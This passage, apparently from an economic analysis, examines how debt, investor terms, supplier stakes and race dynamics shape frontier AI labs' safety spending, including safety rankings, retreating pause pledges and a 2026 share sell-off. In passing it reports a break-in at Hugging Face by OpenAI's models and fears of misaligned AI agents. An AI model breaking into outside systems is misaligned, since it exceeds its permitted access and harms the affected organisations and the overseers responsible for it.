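| Both gain 50% | 0.6 | 40% |

In this model, money makes the winner more careful only if it increases the winner's lead. Funding a close second makes the race more dangerous, even if the second team is more conscientious. A boom that lets new companies enter the race would also tend to increase the risk. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed.

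Some experimental evidence supports the idea that companies trailing in the AI race are the greater safety concern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which two people raced each other and chose between safe and unsafe development. The study tried to separate the effects of the level of risk, the players' attitudes to risk and their position in the race. As its title indicates, it found that falling behind led players towards unsafe development. But players in an experiment have far less to lose than companies do, and they have no colleagues who might object to an unsafe choice.

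Extra money could also fund research that reduces how much safety work slows development. In the Armstrong model this is entirely good. If a unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit instead of a full one, the leader can have twice as much safety for the same loss of speed. But a company might instead use the improvement to go faster, as a driver with better brakes might.

Suppose a company that develops at speed v, between 0 and 1, has a v(2 − v) chance of winning its market and a kv chance of causing a disaster. It chooses the speed that maximizes v(2 − v)(1 − kv). When k is 1, the best speed is 0.42 and the risk of disaster is 42%. Better safety tools then halve k. If the company kept its old speed, the risk would fall to 21%. But its best speed is now 0.67, so the risk falls only to 33%, and the faster development cancels more than half of the safety improvement.

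These numbers are only illustrative, but the trade-off is familiar in economics. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2023 model by Jensen and colleagues of how safety subsidies and the price of compute affect a race. Anthropic's much cheaper classifiers could have a similar effect, because they make each release safer but also remove a reason to delay it.

### When companies can respond to each other

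Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level once, but real companies can speed up or slow down in response to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced company's models get ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

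Suppose two companies' profits each grow by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if both advance only as fast as safety knowledge. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both are better off at the slower pace if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Each may still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race at low risk, may either race or keep to the slower pace at intermediate risk, and have no stable race at high risk, because at least one would do better by slowing down.

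Pacing is easier to sustain when companies care more about distant profits, and a company that needs cash this year can't give much weight to profits a decade away. This supports the prediction that money gives a company room to be careful. But money doesn't remove the two reasons to race that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates from impatience, which are that each company ignores part of the danger it creates for everyone else and that it wants to beat its rivals to the prize.

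*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, almost all the benefit goes to the winner, while a catastrophe harms everyone, whoever causes it. Companies then race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, and the prospect of a more severe catastrophe doesn't deter them. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh depends largely on whether a company makes itself safer by holding back. If a rival will go ahead regardless, a company that holds back gives up the benefit of winning and still faces the danger.

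The two kinds of model also differ on the effects of knowing more about rivals. In the Armstrong model, teams that know more about their rivals take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. Their assumption that progress can be hidden seems closer to the AI industry, where labs release new models every few months and use unreleased ones internally.

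Competition does not always reduce safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider could still invest too little because its customers kept part of the benefit, and having more cash would not change that.

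### How the companies compare

The first prediction implies that labs with rich parents should do more for safety than Anthropic and OpenAI. The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling future AI. The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

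| Company | Large technology company behind it | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | None | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Meta itself | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | None | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | SpaceX | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | None | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | None | F | 0.33 |

Wealth has not been enough to put a company at the top of this ranking. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below both independent American labs. Google DeepMind came close to OpenAI and matched its grade in three areas, but did not beat it in any.

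That does not mean independence makes a lab safer. Among the five American companies, the two independent labs average 2.47 and the other three 1.33. Including the Chinese and European companies nearly closes the gap, with averages of 1.32 for companies with no large technology company behind them and 1.21 for the rest. The American result could also easily be a coincidence, since a random ranking of the five companies would put the same two labs in the top two places one time in ten.

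Changes between editions don't suggest that money improves safety either. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. Meta has since risen to fourth and xAI has fallen to seventh, but Meta was already one of the world's richest companies when it ranked sixth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about eightfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but its grade remained C+. The Institute added two indicators and one reviewer between editions, so small changes in a grade mean little.

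### What the raters reward

The Index measures how well companies document their safety work at least as much as how well they do it. The Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence and that it can't check their claims. The five companies that answered its questionnaire took the top five places. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators.

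Some indicators also favour certain kinds of company. One covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, which is much easier for a new lab to arrange than for a division of Alphabet. Another gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could reasonably reject that position and still test its models carefully.

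We can partly check how much the raters' choices matter by leaving out the two areas that depend most on governance and disclosure. The five American companies stay in the same order, but the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calculated from their letter grades, shrinks from 0.60 to about 0.43. The raters' choices therefore seem to explain some of Anthropic's lead, but not all.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's held, while Google's and xAI's failed. The results support the Index's ranking with evidence that doesn't depend on what companies publish, though they cover only one model from each company and one kind of safety.

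*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety rules on 65 criteria. Scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them. The study is not fully independent of the Index, because both the study and the Index's indicators for safety rules come from SaferAI.

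A tracker published in December 2026 found large differences in how safely AI models behave as agents (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. This suggests that how a company distributes its models may matter as well as its wealth.

A company can earn a high grade for safety practices and still be dangerous, because a lab with good safeguards and extremely powerful models could be more dangerous than a careless lab with weak ones. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). No company scored above a D+ in the Index's area for extreme risks from future AI. The grades also do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face by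 OpenAI's models in July, because the Institute had stopped collecting evidence by then.

### Founders' aims

Founders' beliefs may explain more of the ranking than company finances do. Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. According to Nolan, the company had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It had hardly any revenue then, so revenue can't have been the reason for its interest in safety.

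A company's beliefs can also affect its finances. Amodei argues that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Other companies then almost always took more interest in those practices, he writes. If he is right, safety work attracts talented people, who build better models, which bring in more money. Richer companies could then do more for safety even if wealth had no effect on safety work. However, this evidence comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, who doesn't measure the effect.

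Founders' aims may weaken as a company grows. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to preserve its safety culture. Rapid growth could cause this even without investor pressure, because a company hiring thousands of people can't easily choose them all for their views on AI risk.

### Weaker promises

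Competition seems to have clearly affected the companies' written promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause unilaterally if it approached certain limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

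The other leading companies have done much the same. OpenAI's rules let it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and the Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier promises to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic, saying it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that governments had not yet established a lasting alternative.

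The argument for conditional promises is that a careful company gains little by stopping if a less careful one takes the lead. In the Armstrong model, only the winner's safety matters, so a pause by the safest team could increase the risk of disaster. Amodei similarly argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

The argument against is that nobody stops if every company waits for the others. Each company also has an interest in believing its rivals are less careful. A company that rewrites a promise when keeping it becomes expensive gives outsiders little reason to trust the new version.

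This retreat is fairly strong evidence that money alone doesn't protect safety commitments. Alphabet and Meta could afford a pause far more easily than the independent labs, yet both weakened their promises. In their rules, the companies give competition as the reason, and competition affects rich and poor companies alike.

Competition also affects prices. Without its $600m of price cuts and discounts, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by about 52% in the third quarter of 2026 instead of 47%. Nolan suggests that Anthropic may have been responding to cheaper models from its rivals. But $600m is far more than the roughly $12m a quarter it would have cost to run Anthropic's latest safety classifiers on all its traffic, at the serving costs of early 2026. Price competition on this scale is therefore unlikely to make a lab switch off its classifiers. It does give the lab more reason to hurry,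 since a better model is one of the few ways to avoid competing on price.

### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026, staff at several AI labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists eventually signed.

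Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both act selfishly. Altman said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company has a selfish reason to slow down when the danger is great enough, so the comparison no longer holds.

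Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of misaligned AI agents could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
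2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which costs it little in lost sales. Mowshowitz notes that its prospectus describes AI that improves AI as central to its business, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei's essay describes the same process as a danger and says companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A company can hold both views without contradiction if it believes that the activity is dangerous but that it would lose too much by stopping alone, which is the position of a team in the race model.

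The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the call for a slowdown. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that it was gaining momentum within two days. Public support does not commit a company to slowing down, though. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had examined similar statements from the labs and found that each would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. No company had offered to stop first, and none had defined what would start or end a pause.

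Antitrust law may also make it harder for labs to cooperate on safety, because competitors who agree to limit their output risk prosecution. Lawfare argued that uncertainty about the law discourages such cooperation, and quoted one leading lab as expecting to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same.

Some critics doubt the labs' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objected that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in place would protect the leader's profits. It might also make the leader more careful, since in the Armstrong model a team with a secure lead can take more precautions without losing that lead. The labs' self-interest is therefore a good reason for someone else to design the rules, but it is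 no reason to think a slowdown would fail.

Altman called the competition a "race dynamic in the fog of war" at a conference in November and said it was a bad thing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The "fog" is the labs' uncertainty about one another's unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could reduce that uncertainty, which would make a slowdown easier to sustain, by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning.

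Amodei admits in his November essay that Anthropic's strategy involves a "real tension", because leading the industry gives the company more influence over rivals' safety practices but also makes the industry move faster. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. On the day the company listed its shares, he promised to take as long as necessary to make its models safe and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." That promise is stronger than the conditional wording of the company's policy, and it is unclear which would apply if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic.

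Critics who want a slowdown disagree about whether Anthropic is asking for enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks American companies should pause as soon as possible and the US government should try to negotiate an international agreement.

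*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposed that a single lab pause its research on more capable models for a limited time, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if no other company follows. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving also argues that a promise to pause if others do is harder to keep than it looks, because the lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

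A rich lab could probably afford this. During a shortage of computing power, it could use some of its research chips to serve waiting customers, so its revenue might even rise at first. The main financial loss would come later, when rivals released better models and customers began to leave. A large cash reserve would help the lab survive that loss but would not restore its competitive position.

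## Debt, purchase commitments and investors' terms

A cash reserve can let a lab be more careful, but the lab had to make promises to get the money. A lender expects fixed payments whatever happens, a shareholder expects part of future profits, and a supplier that invests may expect orders. These promises affect which risks are worth taking for the lab.

### How debt can reward a gamble

Suppose a company must choose between two plans. The careful plan will make it worth 100 for certain. The reckless plan will make it worth either 150 or 30, with equal chance, which is 90 on average. If the company has no debt, owners who want the highest average value will choose the careful plan.

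Now suppose the company owes lenders 80. If it is careful, it repays them and the owners keep 20. If it is reckless and succeeds, the owners keep 70. If it is reckless and fails, the lenders take the remaining 30 and the owners get nothing, but because of limited liability they don't have to cover the shortfall. The reckless plan gives the owners 35 on average.

| Plan | Whole company | Owners' share | Lenders' share |
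|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Reckless | 90 | 35 | 55 |

The reckless plan loses 10 overall on average, but the owners gain 15 because the lenders lose 25. Economists call this risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling compared it in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose very little of your own.

If the company owes D, and D is between 30 and 100, the owners expect 100 − D from care and (150 − D)/2 from recklessness. Recklessness is better for them only when D is more than 50, so a company with smaller debts has no reason to change its plans.

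Lenders can also protect themselves. If they expect the owners to gamble, they will lend only 55 in return for a promise of 80, so the owners pay for the waste. Owners therefore often agree to limits on dividends and further borrowing, or pay for independent audits. Jensen and Meckling argue that a loan contract that completely prevented gambling would have to cover most of what the company does. But they also cite the economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, who thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice because a good investment usually benefits both owners and lenders.

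Debt can also make owners refuse to pay for precautions, according to a related argument that Jensen and Meckling credit to Stewart Myers. Suppose the company has already chosen the reckless plan, and the owners could spend 10 of their own money on a precaution that raises the company's value after a failure from 30 to 70. The precaution is worth 20 on average. But the company owes 80, so the lenders would get all of the improvement and the owners would get nothing for their 10.

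Lenders can charge a lab more interest if it takes reckless risks. A hospital that loses its computer systems to an AI-assisted attack never agreed to bear that risk and could not charge the lab for it. The people most exposed to a lab's risks may therefore have much less protection than its lenders.

### When a company can't pay for the harm it causes

The law can make companies pay for the harm they do to strangers, but only up to what they own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a company with too few assets to pay for an accident has too little reason to prevent it. For example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible bill of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

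Suppose a precaution costs $1bn and cuts the chance of a $200bn accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $2bn of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a company with $50bn of assets can lose only $50bn, so the precaution saves it just $0.5bn on average. The company would need more than $100bn of assets for the precaution to save it more than it costs.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, buying it removes the entire 2% chance of having to pay, so the company needs only $50bn of assets for the precaution to be worth buying. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. But under negligence, a court must decide what reasonable care is, which may be difficult when even the labs disagree about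 how to test a new kind of model.

Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If it can't, insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. An insurer could check fairly easily whether a company filters dangerous requests, but it would be much harder to judge whether the company had trained its model safely.

Shavell's argument supports the claim that richer labs should be safer. Anthropic's cash reserves grew greatly in 2026, so it has far more to lose in court than a year earlier. However, if the company failed, its suppliers would compete with accident victims for whatever remained. The harm from the largest accidents would also exceed any company's assets. A company worth $1tn that caused $10tn of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it.

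A large technology company has more assets at stake, but could limit its losses by putting its AI business in a separate subsidiary. One remedy Shavell discusses is for courts to hold the parent company liable for what its subsidiary does.

### Debt and the quality of a service

Debt may also affect the reliability of a lab's ordinary service. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a company's promise of high quality less believable. Suppose cutting quality would save a company 10 this year but cost it 30 in future profits once customers noticed. Owners without debt would lose 20 overall, so they would keep quality high. But if 25 of the 30 would have gone to lenders, the owners would lose only 5 in future profits, so cutting quality would leave them 5 better off.

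Quietly lowering the quality of a model's answers would suit a company that needs to save money to repay lenders, because customers may take months to notice. Anthropic was short of chips, not struggling to repay lenders, when it lowered its default effort in March 2026, so that change is not an example.

Maksimovic and Titman also found that debt can support quality in companies whose assets would sell for a high price if the business closed. One plausible reason is that owners without debt could cut quality, close the company and keep the money from selling its assets. With debt, that money goes to the lenders, so the owners do better by keeping the business open and protecting its reputation. This probably applies more to a cloud company that owns data centres than to an independent lab that rents most of its chips.

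Customers may avoid a heavily indebted company even before its service gets worse. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of the 1970s computer industry. Buyers of large computers needed the manufacturer to stay in business to maintain the machines and develop new software, so demand depended partly on whether they expected the manufacturer to survive. A business that has built its products around one lab's models is in a similar position, though switching to a rival lab is usually easier than replacing a mainframe was.

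### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Independent labs have raised most of their money by selling shares or notes that convert into shares. A lab owes its shareholders no fixed payment, and they lose money if it fails, so the gamble in the first example has no special appeal. But many of the largest shareholders also sell chips or cloud services to the labs, which gives them a different reason to encourage spending.

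OpenAI raised $122bn in March 2026, including $50bn from Amazon, $30bn from Nvidia and $30bn from the Japanese investment company SoftBank, according to inter.capital. Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply the AI industry with computing, provided about two-thirds of the money. A month later Amazon agreed to invest another $5bn in Anthropic immediately and up to $20bn more if certain milestones were met. Google invested $10bn. *Anthropic IPO Preview* also lists November 2025 commitments by Nvidia to invest up to $10bn and by Microsoft to invest up to $5bn, alongside Anthropic's commitment to buy $30bn of Microsoft's cloud services.

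A supplier can profit from an order that harms a company it partly owns. Suppose a cloud supplier owns 15% of a lab and has a 30% profit margin. If the lab orders $1bn of capacity it turns out not to need, the supplier earns $300m on the sale and loses $150m through its shares. The supplier gains overall whenever its profit margin is larger than its percentage stake.

The incentive to oversell is weaker when an order is large enough to endanger the lab. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was probably worth $135bn to $160bn. At the same assumed margin of 30%, Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110bn to Amazon would earn Amazon $33bn over about ten years. Amazon would lose far more if Anthropic collapsed than it could gain by selling Anthropic too much capacity.

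Suppliers also have little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners hold most of a class of shares that generally carries no votes. If Amazon or Google influences how much risk Anthropic takes, it probably does so through the supply of chips or the terms of new funding. Both companies also compete with Anthropic, so they may want it to be a large customer but not to outcompete them.

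Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Anthropic can use it by issuing convertible notes or, after a listing, ordinary shares. Because the money becomes available as capacity arrives, it helps Anthropic pay for the chips, but it doesn't help Anthropic find a replacement if Amazon delivers late.

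Investments by chip makers can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose Nvidia invests $10bn in a lab, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $3bn to make. Nvidia reports $10bn of sales, although no customer has yet paid the lab for anything. If nobody else wanted those chips, Nvidia has in effect bought $10bn of shares for $3bn, and could still make a profit if the shares lost half their value. It can therefore back a riskier plan than an ordinary investor would. In a shortage, however, Nvidia could have sold the chips to someone else, so the investment costs it the full $10bn.

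The European Central Bank warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. That share is too small to explain OpenAI's growth, but lenders and suppliers who rely on a lab's revenue forecasts should know how much of the revenue comes from companies with a stake in its success.

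### Revenue shares, convertible notes and conditions

*OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT. Unlike interest on a loan, this payment falls when sales fall, so it doesn't create the same incentive to gamble. If Microsoft took a fifth of each outcome in the first example, the owners would expect 80 from acting carefully and 72 from acting recklessly, so they would still choose to be careful.

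A revenue share makes each sale less profitable. Suppose a lab charges a customer $1 for requests that cost 60 cents to serve. It keeps 40 cents without a revenue share and 20 cents with a 20% share. Adding a safety filter with a 23.7% overhead, like Anthropic's first classifiers, would cost 14 cents and reduce that 20 cents to 6. But the lab also loses less by delaying a product, since it gives up 20 cents of profit instead of 40 on each dollar of lost sales. OpenAI therefore has less money for safeguards but also less to gain from an early release.

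Convertible notes can encourage or discourage gambling, depending on how much of the gains they give lenders. Suppose the lenders in the first example can exchange their claim of 80 for 80% of the company's shares. If the careful plan makes the company worth 100, they get 80 either way. If the gamble succeeds, they convert and take 120 of the 150, leaving the owners with 30. The owners then expect 15 from the gamble, compared with 20 from the careful plan. If the notes convert into 60% of the shares instead, the owners expect 30 from the gamble and prefer it.

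For Anthropic, this is mostly in the past. Amazon bought $8bn of its convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and by early 2026 they were converting into non-voting preferred shares. Mowshowitz considers the notes behind Anthropic's large accounting losses to be effectively converted already.

Investors can also make their money conditional on a change in the company. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40bn in OpenAI, but could reduce the total to $20bn if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. The $20bn at stake was about one and a half times OpenAI's revenue that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. It had announced plans to restructure before SoftBank made its offer, so the condition may have affected the timing more than the decision. Even so, a lab that needed the money less could have negotiated for longer or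 refused.

### Do purchase commitments work like debt?

OpenAI had no debt in March 2026, and Dina put its lease liabilities at less than $750m. But its $665bn of purchase commitments are about 13 times its annualised revenue in November. Whether OpenAI has an incentive to gamble depends largely on whether those commitments affect it as loans would.

Purchase commitments are similar to debt because the lab owes the same amount when its revenue falls. If a lab has revenue of 100 and fixed compute costs of 80, a 10% fall in revenue halves what it has left, from 20 to 10. A supplier owed 80 by a bankrupt lab is also in much the same position as a lender. In the first example, the owners would make the same choice whether the 80 was a loan or a bill for compute the company had already used.

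But a commitment to buy future compute also gives the lab something of value. Suppose a lab has promised to pay 80 for capacity it no longer needs. If it can rent that capacity to someone else for 48, its net burden is 32, well below the 50 at which the gamble became attractive. If demand for AI falls everywhere and the capacity is worth only 20, the burden rises to 60 and the gamble becomes attractive. Purchase commitments are therefore most like debt when the whole industry is in trouble.

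The right to cancel a contract makes bankruptcy less likely but leaves the supplier with more of the loss. Suppose the company in the first example owes 80 for compute but can cancel the contract if the gamble fails. It would then keep the remaining 30 instead of handing it to the supplier, so the owners expect 50 from the gamble instead of 35. The clearest example is Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which either company can end early. SpaceX can protect itself by renting the chips to another customer, if it can find one.

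Purchase commitments also make delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in $1bn in a month and need $600m of compute. A lab that pays for compute only when it uses it would lose $400m of profit by waiting a month. A lab that has already committed to paying for the compute would lose the full $1bn, unless it could use the chips for research or another product. This pressure exists even when a company is in no danger of bankruptcy, and it probably matters more than risk-shifting for labs that still have plenty of cash.

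### Lenders one step removed

Companies other than the AI labs do much of the borrowing behind AI. One company, created for the purpose, has borrowed about $35bn to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Broadcom, which helps design and supply the chips, guarantees $29bn of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would bear most of the lenders' losses.

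This arrangement weakens some of the protections that Jensen and Meckling describe. A bank that lends directly to a lab can demand financial information and limit the lab's further borrowing. A bank that lends to a data centre company can set rules for that company, but may have no contract with the lab whose payments the loan depends on. A guarantee also gives the bank less reason to investigate the lab. Broadcom has a strong reason to investigate, but it also profits from selling more chips.

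The large technology companies increasingly depend on borrowed money too. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), an analysis for the European Central Bank, found that most of the large US cloud companies had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning that their operations brought in less cash than they spent on new equipment and buildings. The bank counted more than $4tn of AI commitments that don't appear as debt in big technology companies' accounts, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

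Google's and Microsoft's existing businesses remain very profitable, so neither company needs to gamble to avoid bankruptcy. Smaller data centre companies are at greater risk, and if one failed, a lab that rents from it could lose computing capacity.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply between October and December 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early November, after US voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction (a fall of at least 10% from its peak). Later that month the Nasdaq lost 10% in one week, its worst since 2020.

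Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interpreted the November fall as investors' judgement of how companies pay for AI, more than of the technology. Interest rates were rising, and 10-year US government bonds paid close to 5%, so investors had less reason to wait years for an AI company's profits. Nvidia's shares fell 23% that week even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. But its chief executive had just resigned, and some analysts blamed panic.

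OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50bn, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). On 4 December, shares in two companies that build data centres for AI fell especially sharply, CoreWeave by 12.23% and Oracle by 9.44%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026).

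OpenAI was trying to raise $20bn at the time. It had lowered the valuation it was asking for from $1.4tn to $1.25tn, according to *OpenAI增长失速拖累科技股 AI估值泡沫风险凸显* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The lower valuation alone makes little difference, since OpenAI would have to sell about 1.6% of the company instead of 1.4%. The greater danger is that investors become unwilling to provide the much larger sums OpenAI will need later.

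Anthropic is better protected than OpenAI for now, partly because it completed its share sale in November. A lab that raises several years' money in one month can ignore a bad market for a while, unlike one that has to raise money every few months.

Data centre companies will probably feel a shortage of money before the labs do. If the interest rate on a $10bn loan for a new site rises from 7% to 9%, the company pays an extra $200m a year. It may then raise the rent in its next contract, delay the site or cancel it. Nvidia has helped some customers borrow for data centres, but now plans to be "disciplined and selective" about such support, Croucher reported.

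In the longer term, a crash could make computing capacity cheaper. Croucher compares AI with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when many companies that built networks went bankrupt but the networks stayed in use and demand eventually caught up. A lab that survived a similar crash might rent chips at low prices from the new owners of failed data centres. Its service could then become more reliable, although customers of labs that failed would be much worse off.

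It is too early to know how the fall has affected safety work. OpenAI now has flat revenue and very large compute bills, which give it a strong reason to release a better model soon. It said in November that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and it will find those requirements harder to keep to if revenue doesn't recover. If OpenAI delays a promising model despite this pressure, that will be better evidence of its commitment to safety than a delay during a boom.

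A general shortage of money would also slow the industry, which might give safety research time to catch up. But it could make the race closer. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if capability fell by a third at both companies, from 1.5 to 1.0 for the leader and from 1.1 to 0.73 for its rival, the leader's advantage would shrink from 0.4 to 0.27. With fully hostile teams, the risk of disaster would rise from 60% to 73%. The effect would be smaller, or reversed, if the shortage forced the weaker company out of the race.

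### Owners with a lot to lose

The first example leaves out the profits a company will earn later if it survives. Suppose these are worth 60 to its owners. With a debt of 80, care then gives them 20 + 60, or 80. The gamble gives them 35 plus a 50% chance of the 60, worth 30, or 65 in total. The owners prefer care as long as the future profits are worth more than 30.

The version with future profits probably describes Anthropic and OpenAI better. Investors value each company at around $1tn mainly because of what they expect it to earn in later years, so its owners would lose a great deal if it failed. A fall in the company's share price weakens this protection, because it means investors expect lower future profits.

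Patient owners give those later profits more weight. If the 60 arrives in ten years, an owner who discounts future profits by 5% a year values it at about 37 today and prefers care, while one who discounts them by 10% values it at about 23 and prefers the gamble. A founder, or a parent company with other sources of profit, may therefore accept a delay that an investor hoping to sell next year would oppose.

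Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders would like. Jensen and Meckling note that managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy have a reason to avoid gambles that risk one, even when those gambles would benefit the owners. This applies especially to people whose skills or status depend on that company, as a founder's often do.

In *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, Friehe (2007) replied to Shavell that some people who strongly dislike risk and couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause will spend more on precautions than people who could pay. Losing everything may matter more to someone with little than losing the same amount would to someone rich. Shareholders who own many companies can tolerate one failure more easily, so this argument applies better to a founder or an employee than to an investment fund.

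Owners with many other investments have a different reason to be careful. If an AI system made by Anthropic badly damaged the economy, Amazon would lose sales in its shops and cloud business as well as the value of its Anthropic shares. Amazon would therefore bear some of the harm to others that Anthropic would never pay for. But Amazon has limited influence over Anthropic's decisions, and its own AI products also give it a reason to hurry.

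Having a lot to lose makes a company careful only if care helps it keep what it has. Suppose a rival is close behind, and a company has a 40% chance of keeping its future profits of 60 if it is careful and a 50% chance if it gambles. Care is then worth 20 + 24, or 44, and gambling is worth 35 + 30, or 65. In this case, larger future profits make gambling more attractive, because the owners believe they are more likely to lose those profits by being careful.

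## Evidence from airlines, shops and factories

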